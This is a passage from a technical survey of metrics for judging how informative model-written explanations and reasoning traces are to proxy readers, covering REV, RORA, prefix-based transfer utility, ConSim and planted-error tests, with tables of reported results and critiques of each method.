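*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) is designed to credit an explanation only for what it adds to the question and answer together. Its baseline is a vacuous explanation, which restates the question and answer as one sentence, rather than the question.

1. Write the restatement. A model turns "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and "refrigerator" into "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." For pairs of sentences, a template says that one implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the other, and another model paraphrases the result so that the evaluators can't learn the template.

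2. Train two evaluators, both copies of T5 Large, to produce the answer. One gets only the restatement, and the other gets the restatement and the explanation. The training data are right answers with human explanations.

3. Subtract the first evaluator's log probability for the answer from the second's, and average over the test questions.

Suppose a model gives the answer a probability of 0.5 from the question, 0.7 from the restatement and 0.9 from the restatement plus the explanation. The total rise is 0.85 bits. The restatement accounts for 0.49 bits, and the other 0.36 are the explanation's REV score. A positive score means the explanation adds support for the answer, zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it makes the answer less likely.

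Chen and colleagues tried this on four datasets with human-written explanations. ECQA and CoS-E cover the same kind of commonsense question, but ECQA's explanations are better. QuaRTz asks how one quantity affects another.

| Source of the explanation | ECQA | CoS-E | QuaRTz | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.794 | 0.242 | 1.392 | 0.075 |
| Model, given the right answer | 0.781 | 0.405 | 1.370 | 0.008 |
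| Model, answer before explanation | 0.584 | 0.231 | 1.345 | 0.006 |
| Model, explanation before answer | 0.560 | 0.120 | 1.017 | 0.005 |

Human explanations score lower in CoS-E than in ECQA, which fits their reputation. Chen and colleagues attribute the near-zero e-SNLI scores to explanations that follow a formula such as "A implies B". The baseline is another likely cause, because a sentence saying that the premise contradicts the hypothesis already gives the label, and even an excellent explanation can't add to that.

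To compare REV with human judgement, Chen and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each explanation for 230 ECQA questions on whether it justified the answer and, if so, how much it added to the question and answer. The average ratings put the four sources of explanations in the same order as REV. LAS and the plain accuracy gain reversed the bottom two sources and also gave high scores to pure restatements. This favours REV, but there were only four sources, and the rankings differ only in the order of two of them.

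They also scored 250 explanations that GPT-3 had written for right answers. In 80 percent of cases, the sign of REV matched the workers' verdict on whether the explanation supported the answer. LAS was zero for 56 percent of the explanations, which often means only that the proxy model could predict the answer without the explanation. But the explanations were high-quality, so a metric that called all of them supportive might also have agreed with the workers most of the time.

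Some individual scores are odd. Asked what happens if you do housework all day, one model answered "get tired" and explained that "it's likely to happen if you are getting tired". This explanation is practically a restatement, yet it scored 1.36, well above the human average of 0.79. This may be because the evaluator sees neither the question nor the options, so it has to work out which words in the restatement are the answer. An explanation that repeats those words makes this easier.

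As a check, Chen and colleagues scored sentences from a knowledge base that mentioned the right answer but were unrelated to the question. These averaged 0.26, while human explanations for the same questions averaged 1.14. But for a question about where to put a car near your house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 and the human explanation scored 0.48.

Jiang and colleagues object that people judge an explanation with the question in front of them, while REV's evaluators never see the question. A restatement of the question, used as the explanation, scored 0.436 on REV, but no set of human explanations in their own tests scored above 0.284.

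### RORA: training the reader to disregard the leak

Jiang and colleagues keep the question as the baseline and try to discount the leak within the explanation. If R is the explanation and L is its leaking part, they want the conditional V-information of the rest:

score = I(R without L → Y | question)

Leaks and reasons share the same sentences, so nobody can cut L out cleanly. RORA trains an evaluator to ignore it instead.

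1. Find the leaking words. A very small model, FastText, learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. An attribution method estimates how much each word contributed to the predictions across the dataset, and words above a threshold count as leaks. The model has to be small because a larger one might follow the reasoning and flag that too.

2. Write altered copies. T5 refills the flagged spots once for each possible answer. "The answer is True" stays the same in one copy and becomes "The answer is False" in the other, but the question keeps its real answer in both. Words that don't depend on the answer mostly come back unchanged.

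3. Train the evaluator on all the copies. A flagged word now points to the right answer in one copy and to a wrong one in another. An extra penalty, from a method called invariant risk minimization, pushes the evaluator towards predictions that work equally well on every copy.

4. Train a second model on the questions alone. The score is the evaluator's log probability for the right answer, given the original explanation, minus the second model's.

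The main test used questions from StrategyQA, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation was that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. Jiang and colleagues added three artificial versions: the human explanation followed by "The answer is True", a restatement of the question and answer, and "The answer is True" alone. A good metric should give the human explanation nearly the same score with or without the added answer, and give the other two versions a much lower score.

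| Metric | Human explanation | Human explanation plus answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA with a stronger evaluator | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Plain V-information | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Plain accuracy gain | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

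Only RORA passes. If the scores use natural logarithms, going from an even guess to certainty is worth 0.69, so the 0.673 for a bare answer is close to the most any text could earn on a yes-or-no question. REV fails here because a restatement of a yes-or-no question settles the answer. LAS gives no score for the two versions that state the answer, because every item falls into the leaking group.

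On ECQA, where the answer options differ from question to question, human explanations scored 1.30 under RORA, the same explanations with the answer added scored 1.33, and the answer alone scored 0.025. The restatements still scored 0.325, a quarter of the human score. REV also ranked the four versions sensibly on this dataset, while LAS ranked the bare answer highest.

Jiang and colleagues then had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama2-7B and Flan-T5 Large explain the StrategyQA answers, and crowd workers rated the explanations for 229 questions on a scale from −1 to 3.

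| Explainer | Human rating | RORA | Plain V-information | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 0.283 | 0.501 | −0.066 | 0.161 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 0.253 | 0.412 | −0.083 | 0.215 |
| Llama2-7B | 1.16 | 0.100 | 0.155 | −0.035 | 0.084 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.39 | 0.061 | 0.102 | −0.013 | 0.027 |

RORA ranks the four explainers in the same order as the workers do, but so does plain V-information, which doesn't correct for leakage. The correction matters more for the size of the scores. It lowers GPT-4's score by 44 percent and the score for the human lists of facts by only 5 percent. GPT-4's explanations look about four times as informative as the human ones before the correction, and about two and a half times as informative after it.

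For individual explanations, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. RORA still leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained, so it can't replace a human reader in judging a particular explanation. The comparison leaves out plain V-information, so it's hard to tell how much of RORA's improvement over REV comes from handling leakage and how much from letting the evaluator see the question.

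RORA's scores also depend on its settings. With a loose threshold for flagging words, restatements kept a clearly positive score, while a stricter threshold lowered it to about zero. A very large penalty pushed the scores of genuine explanations towards zero as well. RORA isn't designed to check whether an explanation is true, and it needs enough explained questions to train several models, so it can't be used for a quick test with 200 questions and a prompt.

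The artificial explanations are easier to reuse than the metric. A tester can write the same three versions for a few dozen questions and run them through the correction in use, whether a mask, a judge or LAS. If the bare answer still scores high, the correction has missed the leak. If the human explanation drops to the level of the bare answer, the correction has removed the reasoning too.

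## Showing the explanation in parts

Another way to deal with leakage is to show the proxy model only the beginning of the explanation, so that it can't copy an answer that comes later. This suits reasoning traces, which usually state their answer late. Roytburg and colleagues found that in traces that ended with the right answer, the answer typically first appeared 87 to 89 percent of the way through. A tester can also show longer and longer openings to find out which part of a trace helps.

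### From a trace to a curve

Suppose a model writes this very short trace for the Kremlin question:

```
I need to compare the two areas. The Kremlin covers 68 acres.
Disneyland covers 85 acres. So the Kremlin would fit.
```

A prefix is the first part of a trace, shown alone. These four sentences make four prefixes, the last of which is the whole trace. The proxy model gets the question with each prefix in a separate run, and the tester plots the model's accuracy over many questions against the share of the trace shown. If the proxy model first answers correctly after the third sentence, it must have compared the numbers itself or guessed, but if it needs the fourth, it may only have copied the conclusion. The potential that Bachmann and colleagues measured is the height of such a curve for a single question.

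Real traces run to hundreds of sentences, so the tester has to choose where to cut them. Cheng and colleagues divided each trace at sentence boundaries into ten parts of about equal length, while Roytburg and colleagues added three sentences at a time. Either way, the method takes many runs. Testing 200 questions with ten prefixes and an empty one, with five replies for each combination, takes 11,000 runs, compared with 400 for the basic test.

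The empty prefix matters because the curve's height includes what the proxy model already knew. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, gave traces from seven reasoning models to readers that pick an option without writing anything. One reader, Jev, was right 66.7 percent of the time from the question alone and 75.9 percent of the time after reading the last 1,000 or so tokens of the complete trace. Another, GPT-6 Luna, improved from 56.0 to 75.8 percent. Jev was more accurate at every reported stage, but the complete traces helped Luna about twice as much. Averaging each curve without accounting for its starting point would make the traces seem more helpful to Jev.

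Early prefixes can also make Jev's answers worse. After the first tenth of a trace, 6.2 percent of Jev's answers changed from wrong to right and 3.7 percent from right to wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the first tenth lowered Jev's accuracy by 0.4 points, although the end of the complete trace raised it by 10.9. On a set of difficult medical questions, the first tenth alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

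### Answering at once or reasoning on

At the end of a prefix, the tester can make the proxy model answer immediately or let it continue reasoning first. Suppose the model has read only that the Kremlin covers 68 acres. To answer immediately, it must already have some idea of Disneyland's size. If it can continue reasoning, it may recall Disneyland's size and compare the two. An immediate answer therefore shows what the proxy model can take directly from the text, while letting it continue shows whether the text helps it reason its way to an answer.

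*Drop the Act* (2026) uses forced answers on the explainer itself to find the first step at which it would give the right answer if stopped. This tests whether the model keeps writing after its answer is settled, which concerns faithfulness, not usefulness to a weaker model.

Cheng and colleagues ran both versions. The three explainers were Qwen3-4B, a later "Thinking" version of the same size, and GPT-OSS-20B. The four weaker readers were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-0.6B, SmolLM3-3B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In the forced version, they closed the reasoning section of the prompt and added a line such as "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is". In the free version, they left the section open and let the reader continue for up to 32,768 tokens. They collected five replies for each prefix and took the most common answer.

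For each trace, they then compared the point where the reader was first right with the point where the trace first stated the complete answer. The figures below cover cases where the explainer was right and the reader was right at least once.

| Questions | Forced answer first right before the trace stated the answer | Free continuation first right before the trace stated the answer |
|---|---|---|
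| AIME (competition maths) | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam) | 64.4% | Not reported |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 40.1% | 77.1% |

### Competition maths: copying or continuing

On AIME, 94.5 percent of the first correct forced answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. The four readers had nearly identical curves, although their accuracy with their own reasoning ranged from 16 to 46 percent. For problems like these, a forced-answer curve mostly shows where the trace states the answer.

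That can distort a comparison of explainers. Suppose two traces contain the same reasoning, but the answer appears 60 percent of the way through the first, followed by checking, and 90 percent of the way through the second. With ten prefixes, a reader that copies the answer is right on five prefixes of the first trace and two of the second. The averages are 50 and 20 percent, and the 30-point difference comes only from where the answer appears.

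With free continuation, 88.1 percent of first successes came before the trace stated the answer, so copying can't explain most of them. Luck could explain some, however, because each reader had several chances to succeed. A reader that solves a problem in 30 percent of its attempts without help will get at least three of five replies right about 16 percent of the time. Over six prefixes, it will do so at least once about 66 percent of the time, even if the prefixes make no difference. A tester can check for luck by running the empty prefix as many times as there are prefixes and counting how often the reader succeeds at least once.

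Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at cases where the reader failed with the empty prefix but succeeded with a longer one before the trace had stated the answer. They found 494 such cases among 1,080 combinations of explainer, reader and problem, and had another model classify what the first successful prefix contained. In 48 percent of the cases, the prefix mainly set up an approach, such as a useful equation or a division into cases. In 47 percent, it already contained concrete progress, such as an intermediate result, and the rest were mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, so the near-even split is only approximate. Also, a reader that failed once with the empty prefix might still be able to solve the problem alone.

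Li and Goyal's results are less favourable to free continuation. They used maths problems that their readers could rarely solve alone. When given prefixes covering 20 to 80 percent of a stronger model's trace, the readers succeeded 26.7 percent of the time on average, and 18.6 percent of those prefixes already contained the right answer. Some readers rejected a right answer in the prefix and went on to a wrong one, so a low score with free continuation doesn't always mean that the prefix lacked the necessary information.

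The two studies' results are compatible because the studies measured success differently. Li and Goyal averaged success over the prefixes, whereas Cheng and colleagues recorded the first success at any prefix. A reader that succeeds at one of eight prefixes would score only 1/8 by Li and Goyal's measure but would count as successful by Cheng and colleagues'.

### Exams and puzzles: knowledge and partial answers

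On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, the readers' forced-answer curves were already well apart at the empty prefix and kept much the same order until they came together near the end. Nearly two-thirds of first successes came before the trace stated the answer. These successes don't necessarily show that the readers learned from the reasoning, because many readers could have known the answer or chosen a plausible option without it. For this kind of question, the tester should subtract each reader's score on the empty prefix before interpreting the curve.

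In ZebraLogic, the reader fills in a grid that assigns names, phones and other attributes to houses. Forty percent of the first correct forced answers came before the complete solution appeared in the trace. But by the time readers were first right, an average of 82.8 percent of the grid's cells had already appeared, so there was little left to work out. With free continuation, readers had seen only 37.7 percent of the cells on average.

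A detector that searches for the complete answer would find no leakage in either group of prefixes. For answers with several parts, the tester should therefore record how many parts the prefix already contains. A success with a third of the grid visible is much better evidence of reasoning than one with four-fifths visible.

Cheng and colleagues also used the prefixes to decide when an explainer could stop. They didn't need to know the right answer, because they stopped the trace once all the readers agreed on one. On AIME, with four readers answering at once, 67 percent of first agreements came after the trace had stated the answer. When the agreement had to last for two prefixes in a row, the figure was 92 percent, and the agreed answers were 1.5 points more accurate than the explainers' own. This stricter rule used 82 percent of the trace on average. So agreement can show that a prefix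 is sufficient, but on these problems the prefix usually states the answer already.

### Transfer utility: turning the curve into a score

Roytburg and colleagues used prefix curves to compare twelve open reasoning models. Each model answered 7,033 questions, for a total of 84,396 traces. The questions came from MATH (5,000 competition problems), GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions) and the American law school admission test, the LSAT (1,585 logic questions). The proxy models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B.

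The proxy model received each prefix as the start of its own reply and could continue for up to 1,024 tokens. If it still hadn't given a readable answer, the researchers added "The answer is" and made it finish. Llama needed this forced ending in about 1 percent of cases on MATH but in 98 percent on GPQA and the LSAT.

The researchers compute two versions of transfer utility. The first-order version is the average height of the curve:

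first-order transfer utility = average accuracy over all prefix lengths

Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly the first successes are spread along the trace. Let h(x) be the share of traces for which the proxy model is first right at prefix length x, leaving out traces with which it never succeeds. The score is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of spread, divided by its largest possible value:

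second-order transfer utility = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log(number of prefix lengths)

The measure is 0 percent if every first success comes at the same point and 100 percent if the first successes are spread evenly. The study used 50 prefix lengths, but this example uses five. Suppose that once a proxy model is right, it stays right on all longer prefixes. The figures are percentages.

| Explainer | 20% shown | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | First-order | Second-order |
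|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steady progress | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| B: two bursts | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 68 | 42 |
| C: answer at the start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D: answer at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

For B, 60 percent of first successes come at the first prefix and 40 percent at the last, so the second-order score is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) / log 5 = 0.42. The second-order score is meant to detect cases like explainer C, which gets a perfect first-order score just by stating the answer immediately.

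These are the rankings across the three sets of questions. In the last column, 1 means the shortest traces.

| Explainer | Accuracy (%) | First-order rank | Second-order rank | Rank for shortness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
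| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate explainer but came eleventh in first-order transfer utility. It solved 96 percent of MATH problems, and the proxy models averaged 35 percent when given its prefixes. Kimi-K2-Thinking solved 93 percent, and the proxy models averaged 60 percent with its prefixes.

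Shorter traces tend to have higher second-order transfer utility, and the correlation between the score and trace length is −0.91. Part of this probably comes from the way the researchers cut the traces. The first prefix is always three sentences, which is 1 percent of a 300-sentence trace but 10 percent of a 30-sentence one. If the proxy model could have answered a question alone, its first success will come right at the start of any long trace, but at varying points in short traces of different lengths. Short traces can therefore get a high second-order score even if their reasoning isn't spread more evenly. Ranking explainers by this score would be unsafe unless their traces were first matched for length.

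### Accuracy and length

Across the 36 combinations of explainer and question set, first-order transfer utility correlated at −0.39 with the explainer's accuracy. Roytburg and colleagues give an interval of −0.42 to −0.36 and conclude that current training produces traces that work for strong models but are hard for weaker ones to use. The interval is narrow because they resampled the traces but kept the same twelve explainers, so it doesn't reflect how much the result might change with twelve others.

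Combining the question sets also strengthens the correlation, because explainers were most accurate on MATH, where the proxy models' curves were lowest. The correlation within each set, calculated from the published scores, is only about −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on the LSAT. With twelve explainers, none of these can be distinguished from zero. There is therefore good evidence, including GPT-OSS-120B's results, that accuracy doesn't guarantee helpful traces, but only weak evidence that more accurate models write less helpful ones.

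The choice of questions may also affect the scores. The paper's main text limits scoring to questions that all twelve explainers got right. Its appendix describes scoring each explainer on every question it got right, and reports 63,531 such traces, three times as many as the 1,761 shared questions could supply. If the main scores were computed as the appendix describes, less accurate explainers were scored on easier questions. QwQ-32B, for example, got only 40 percent of the MATH problems right and ranked fourth there in transfer utility. The researchers also left the empty prefix out of the curve. This doesn't affect a ranking based on shared questions, but when the questions differ, it credits some explainers for questions the proxy model could already answer without an explanation.

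Accuracy and helpfulness could plausibly diverge, because reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer puts no pressure on the wording of a trace. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that such training can let a model's reasoning drift arbitrarily far from ordinary human language while its answers keep improving. Their proof does not show how far these twelve models have drifted.

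Length correlates much more clearly with transfer utility, at +0.68 overall and between +0.69 and +0.83 within each question set. Longer traces may help because they skip fewer steps. But the method also favours them, since it measures prefixes as shares of the trace. OpenReasoning-32B's traces averaged 5,716 tokens and Gemma-3-12B's 686, so the first 12 percent of a typical OpenReasoning trace is as long as a whole Gemma trace.

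To control for length, the researchers predicted each explainer's score from its average trace length, then ranked the explainers by the difference between their actual and predicted scores. Across all 36 combinations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the original. Within the question sets, it was 0.80 for the LSAT but only 0.41 for MATH and 0.44 for GPQA, and neither of these lower values is distinguishable from chance. The ranking therefore depends heavily on length in two of the three sets. The adjustment may also remove real differences in helpfulness, because writing out a missing step makes a trace longer. A plot of accuracy against the number of tokens shown would be useful because it compares explainers at equal length.

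### Answers in the prefixes and the choice of reader

Removing every prefix that already contained the answer changed the rankings less than controlling for length did, but Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. Much of its advantage on those two sets therefore came from stating the answer before the end. OpenReasoning-32B ranked first on all three sets after the correction. In a hand-labelled sample, the detectors missed between 14 and 29 percent of the sentences that stated an answer, so the correction is imperfect.

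The researchers also tested traces that reached a wrong answer. If the score measured only how readily a proxy model copies, wrong traces from the highest-scoring explainers should mislead it most. Wrong traces lowered the proxy models' accuracy by an average of 33 points, but the models tended to be more accurate on wrong traces from explainers whose right traces helped more, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.81. Copying can't explain this pattern, though some of the wrong traces may have contained sound reasoning and an answer in an unreadable format.

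The choice of proxy model made little difference to the ranking. Rankings from Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B had an average correlation of 0.90, and those from a third small reader, OLMo-3-7B, largely matched both. Rankings from stronger readers, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, were also similar, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.93 with Phi's. Aggarwal and colleagues found far less agreement, probably because their four explainers were nearly equal. Agreement also doesn't show that the readers are responding to good reasoning, since their rankings would also agree if all of them just benefited from longer traces.

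One stronger reader, Qwen2.5-14B, also made it possible to estimate the same-family advantage. When it replaced Phi on a sample of MATH problems, scores rose by 33 points for the four explainers built on Qwen models and by 24 points for the other eight. The Qwen-based explainers moved up two places on average. On GPQA, their scores rose by 4 points more than the others' did, and they moved up one place.

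### Whether the score predicts error checking

A trace that helps a weak model finish a problem might also be easier for that model to check, which matters for AI oversight because a weaker model may have to judge a stronger one's work. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues showed small models a question and a complete trace and asked whether the reasoning was fully correct.

The researchers used two kinds of wrong trace. For the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted an error into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer. This let the researchers use the same questions for every explainer, but Gemini's habits might make the edits recognizable. The second kind was natural mistakes on questions that most of the explainers got wrong.

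The small models were scored on precision and F1. Precision is the share of traces flagged as wrong that are wrong. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of wrong traces that the checker flags. The table shows how each measure correlates with first-order transfer utility across eleven explainers, with Phi-3-Mini as the checker.

| Questions | Errors | Precision | Precision, length controlled | F1 | F1, length controlled |
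|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Inserted | +0.90 | +0.84 | +0.85 | +0.75 |
| MATH | Natural | +0.87 | +0.48 | +0.81 | +0.58 |
| LSAT | Inserted | +0.82 | +0.73 | +0.66 | +0.48 |
| LSAT | Natural | +0.66 | +0.45 | +0.59 | +0.08 |
| GPQA | Inserted | +0.77 | −0.09 | +0.06 | −0.17 |
| GPQA | Natural | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.71 | −0.44 |

With only eleven explainers, a correlation has to be above about 0.6 to stand out from chance. On MATH, the relationship clearly holds for inserted errors after controlling for length, but it is uncertain for natural ones. Phi flagged 81 percent of DeepSeek-R1's natural mistakes on MATH but only 35 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's.

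On the LSAT, higher transfer utility went with fewer false alarms but not with more detected errors. When the errors were inserted, the correlation with recall was −0.32, which could be chance. On GPQA, no relationship remained after controlling for length, probably because a small model can follow a science argument without knowing whether its facts are true. Phi's average accuracy on right and wrong GPQA traces was 54 to 57 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so there was little success for a score to predict. Phi flagged none of Kimi-K2-Thinking's natural mistakes on GPQA, even though Kimi's traces ranked second in transfer utility.

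The result also depends on the checker. With inserted errors on MATH, OLMo-3-7B showed nearly the same relationship as Phi, with an F1 correlation of +0.84, but with natural errors the correlation was only +0.14. For Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation with inserted errors was −0.61, but that model did worse than guessing at the task. A tester who wants to use transfer utility to choose models for oversight should first confirm that the checker can do the task, then measure its error detection directly.

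### Reward models and hidden traces

Choosing traces by reward would take less compute, since a reward model needs only one pass per trace and no prefixes, but it would do almost nothing to select the traces that help a weaker model. Roytburg and colleagues tried three reward models, two that gave each trace a single score and one that scored every step. For individual traces, the correlation between these scores and first-order transfer utility was between −0.09 and +0.02. When the researchers compared averages for each explainer, the two single-score models had weak negative correlations of −0.26 and −0.30, which shrank to −0.08 and −0.09 on questions that all the explainers had answered correctly.

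None of these results cover closed models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which return only summaries of their reasoning. A tester could cut a summary into prefixes and score it in the same way, but the score couldn't show how much the hidden trace would have helped, because the summary may omit steps that the proxy model needed or be clearer than the original.

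## Checking whether the explanation was used, ignored or wrongly trusted

A gain doesn't show what the proxy model did with the explanation. The model may have ignored it and answered as it would have without it, which makes a good explanation look useless. Or it may have followed a bad explanation, which lowers the score if the target is the true answer but raises it if the target is the explainer's answer.

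### Readers that answer from their own knowledge

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had language models predict the decisions of a text classifier, such as one that sorts biographies by profession. Each model's prompt contained 20 texts and the classifier's decisions on them, with or without explanations. The model then had to predict the decisions on 20 new texts without explanations. The classifier had misjudged half of the texts, so a model that always gave the true label would score about 50 percent.

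With the real class names in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini did no better with explanations than without them. The researchers suspected it was classifying the texts itself. When they renamed the classes Class_0, Class_1 and so on, the explanations clearly helped.

In 2026 Poché and colleagues repeated the test with six sets of texts, four readers and three kinds of explanation. The first kind, concepts, lists words that describe a pattern inside the classifier and notes whether the pattern supports or opposes a class. The second, word attributions, estimates how much each word influenced a decision. The third, rationales, gives written reasons. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rationales because the classifiers can't generate text.

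The table compares each reader's score when given explanations to its score on a matching prompt without them. There were three concept prompts. A score counts as higher or lower only if the difference is statistically significant.

| Reader | Concepts | Word attributions | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Higher on all three prompts | Higher | No clear difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Higher on two of three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
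| Phi-4 | Higher on all three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lower on two of three | Lower | Lower |

Even the gains from concepts were generally only one to three points. Llama, the weakest of the four readers, did worse with most explanations than without them.

Given only a task description and the class names, the readers scored above 70 percent on several datasets, which requires predicting at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. They had no information about the classifier, so they presumably found the same texts misleading. On IMDB film reviews, however, readers given this minimal prompt judged the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's decisions. Their answers matched the true label more than 90 percent of the time but the classifier's decision only about half the time.

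The content of the explanations made surprisingly little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against it. Both methods averaged 71.2 percent. Explanations helped most with classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

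Between 77 and 90 percent of predictions stayed the same between prompt types. Adding examples or explanations therefore changed some answers, but average scores barely moved, so most of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

Poché and colleagues point out that these results don't prove the readers ignored the explanations. The explanations may have added little to the information the readers already had, which is especially likely for the rationales, since another model wrote them. The readers also had no more than 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger models might behave differently.

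Attaching each explanation to the wrong example can help show whether the reader uses the explanations. If the predictions stay the same, the reader isn't using them. If the score falls, the reader is using them, and a small gain from correctly matched explanations means they contained little useful new information.

### Hiding the class names

Replacing the class names with neutral labels stops the reader from classifying the texts directly, but it creates a new way to score well without learning anything about the classifier. Suppose the prompt contains this example:

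```
Text: He replaces knees and hips at a hospital in Leeds.
Label: Class_0
Concept: surgeon (highly supportive)
```

The reader can now match Class_0 to surgeon, so it can go back to classifying the biographies itself and write "Class_0" for each surgeon.

Poché and colleagues measured this with a baseline whose only concepts were the class names. When the prompt showed the real names, the baseline scored within 0.2 points of having no explanation. With the names hidden, it beat having no explanation by 13.8 points and the best real method by 2.2, so that method must have gained about 11.6 points over no explanation. Much of that gain could also have come from decoding the labels, since "Dentistry" and "teeth" identify a class almost as well as "dentist" does. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because synonyms would still identify the classes.

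The researchers recommend including a baseline like this one in any test with hidden names. They also recommend including many of the classifier's mistakes, because those are the cases where predicting its output differs from solving the task. The task should be new or difficult enough that the reader can't solve it from prior knowledge. Testers should use several readers, favour the more capable ones and report each separately, since an average would have hidden Llama's losses. They should also repeat the test often enough to get stable estimates, and report both the size and the significance of each gain, because a one-point gain can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

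### Readers that follow bad reasoning

In ConSim, the reader can easily ignore the explanations because they belong to other texts. In the basic test, the explanation addresses the question itself, so the greater risk may be that the reader trusts it too readily.

When Pal and colleagues had five models share reasoning on MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations, agreement rose from 25 to 66 percent, partly because the models agreed on wrong answers. The researchers inserted each reasoning trace where the receiving model's own reasoning would normally go, so nothing marked it as another model's work.

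GPT-OSS-20B got 45 percent right with an empty trace but only 24 percent with a trace from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 21-point drop is too large to plausibly be chance, even with 100 questions. Copying a stated answer probably doesn't explain it either, because another model had removed the answers from the traces. With the answers left in, the score was only slightly lower, at 21 percent.

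GPT-OSS-20B was the stronger model in this pair. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 14 percent with its own traces and between 21 and 34 percent with traces from the other four models. So a weak reader can benefit from a stronger model's reasoning even when much of it leads to wrong answers. To find out whether the reader would detect a mistake, the tester has to insert one into the reasoning deliberately.

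### Planting an error

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school arithmetic problem and had them finish it. In one version, they changed the result of a single calculation. In one problem, a boy has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and then gives away half. The altered solution gave 42 + 14 as 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

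The figures below are percentages of right answers on 100 problems for nine of the models.

| Reader | Correct beginning | Beginning with an error | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 | −58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 | −56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 | −35 |
| Ministral 8B | 98 | 69 | −29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 | −25 |
| Mistral Large | 97 | 89 | −8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 | −7 |
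| Qwen3 235B | 99 | 96 | −3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 | +1 |

None of the large models lost more than 8 points. In one problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out a typo in the partial solution, corrected it and got the right answer. The five smaller models, which are the most likely to be used as proxies, lost between 25 and 58 points. *Fragile Thoughts* has no condition without a partial solution, so it can't show whether a flawed one is worse than none. A tester needs that third condition to tell whether the flawed solution harmed the model or only failed to help it.

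The source of the error mattered too. When the researchers kept the correct equation but added that the problem's author believed a false one, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 90 to 73 percent, but most of the other models lost little. In one case, Ministral 8B reinterpreted the whole problem rather than adopting the false equation, and answered 60 instead of 45. A tester who checks only whether the planted number appears in the reply would miss this kind of harm.

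An early mistake can mislead a reader. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), slightly altering a correct first step substantially reduced accuracy.

### When the last line outweighs the reasoning

A planted error in the steps may have no effect if the explanation still ends with the right answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this on school arithmetic by varying the reasoning and the final answer line separately and measuring the percentage of right answers.

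| Steps | Final answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | 99 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

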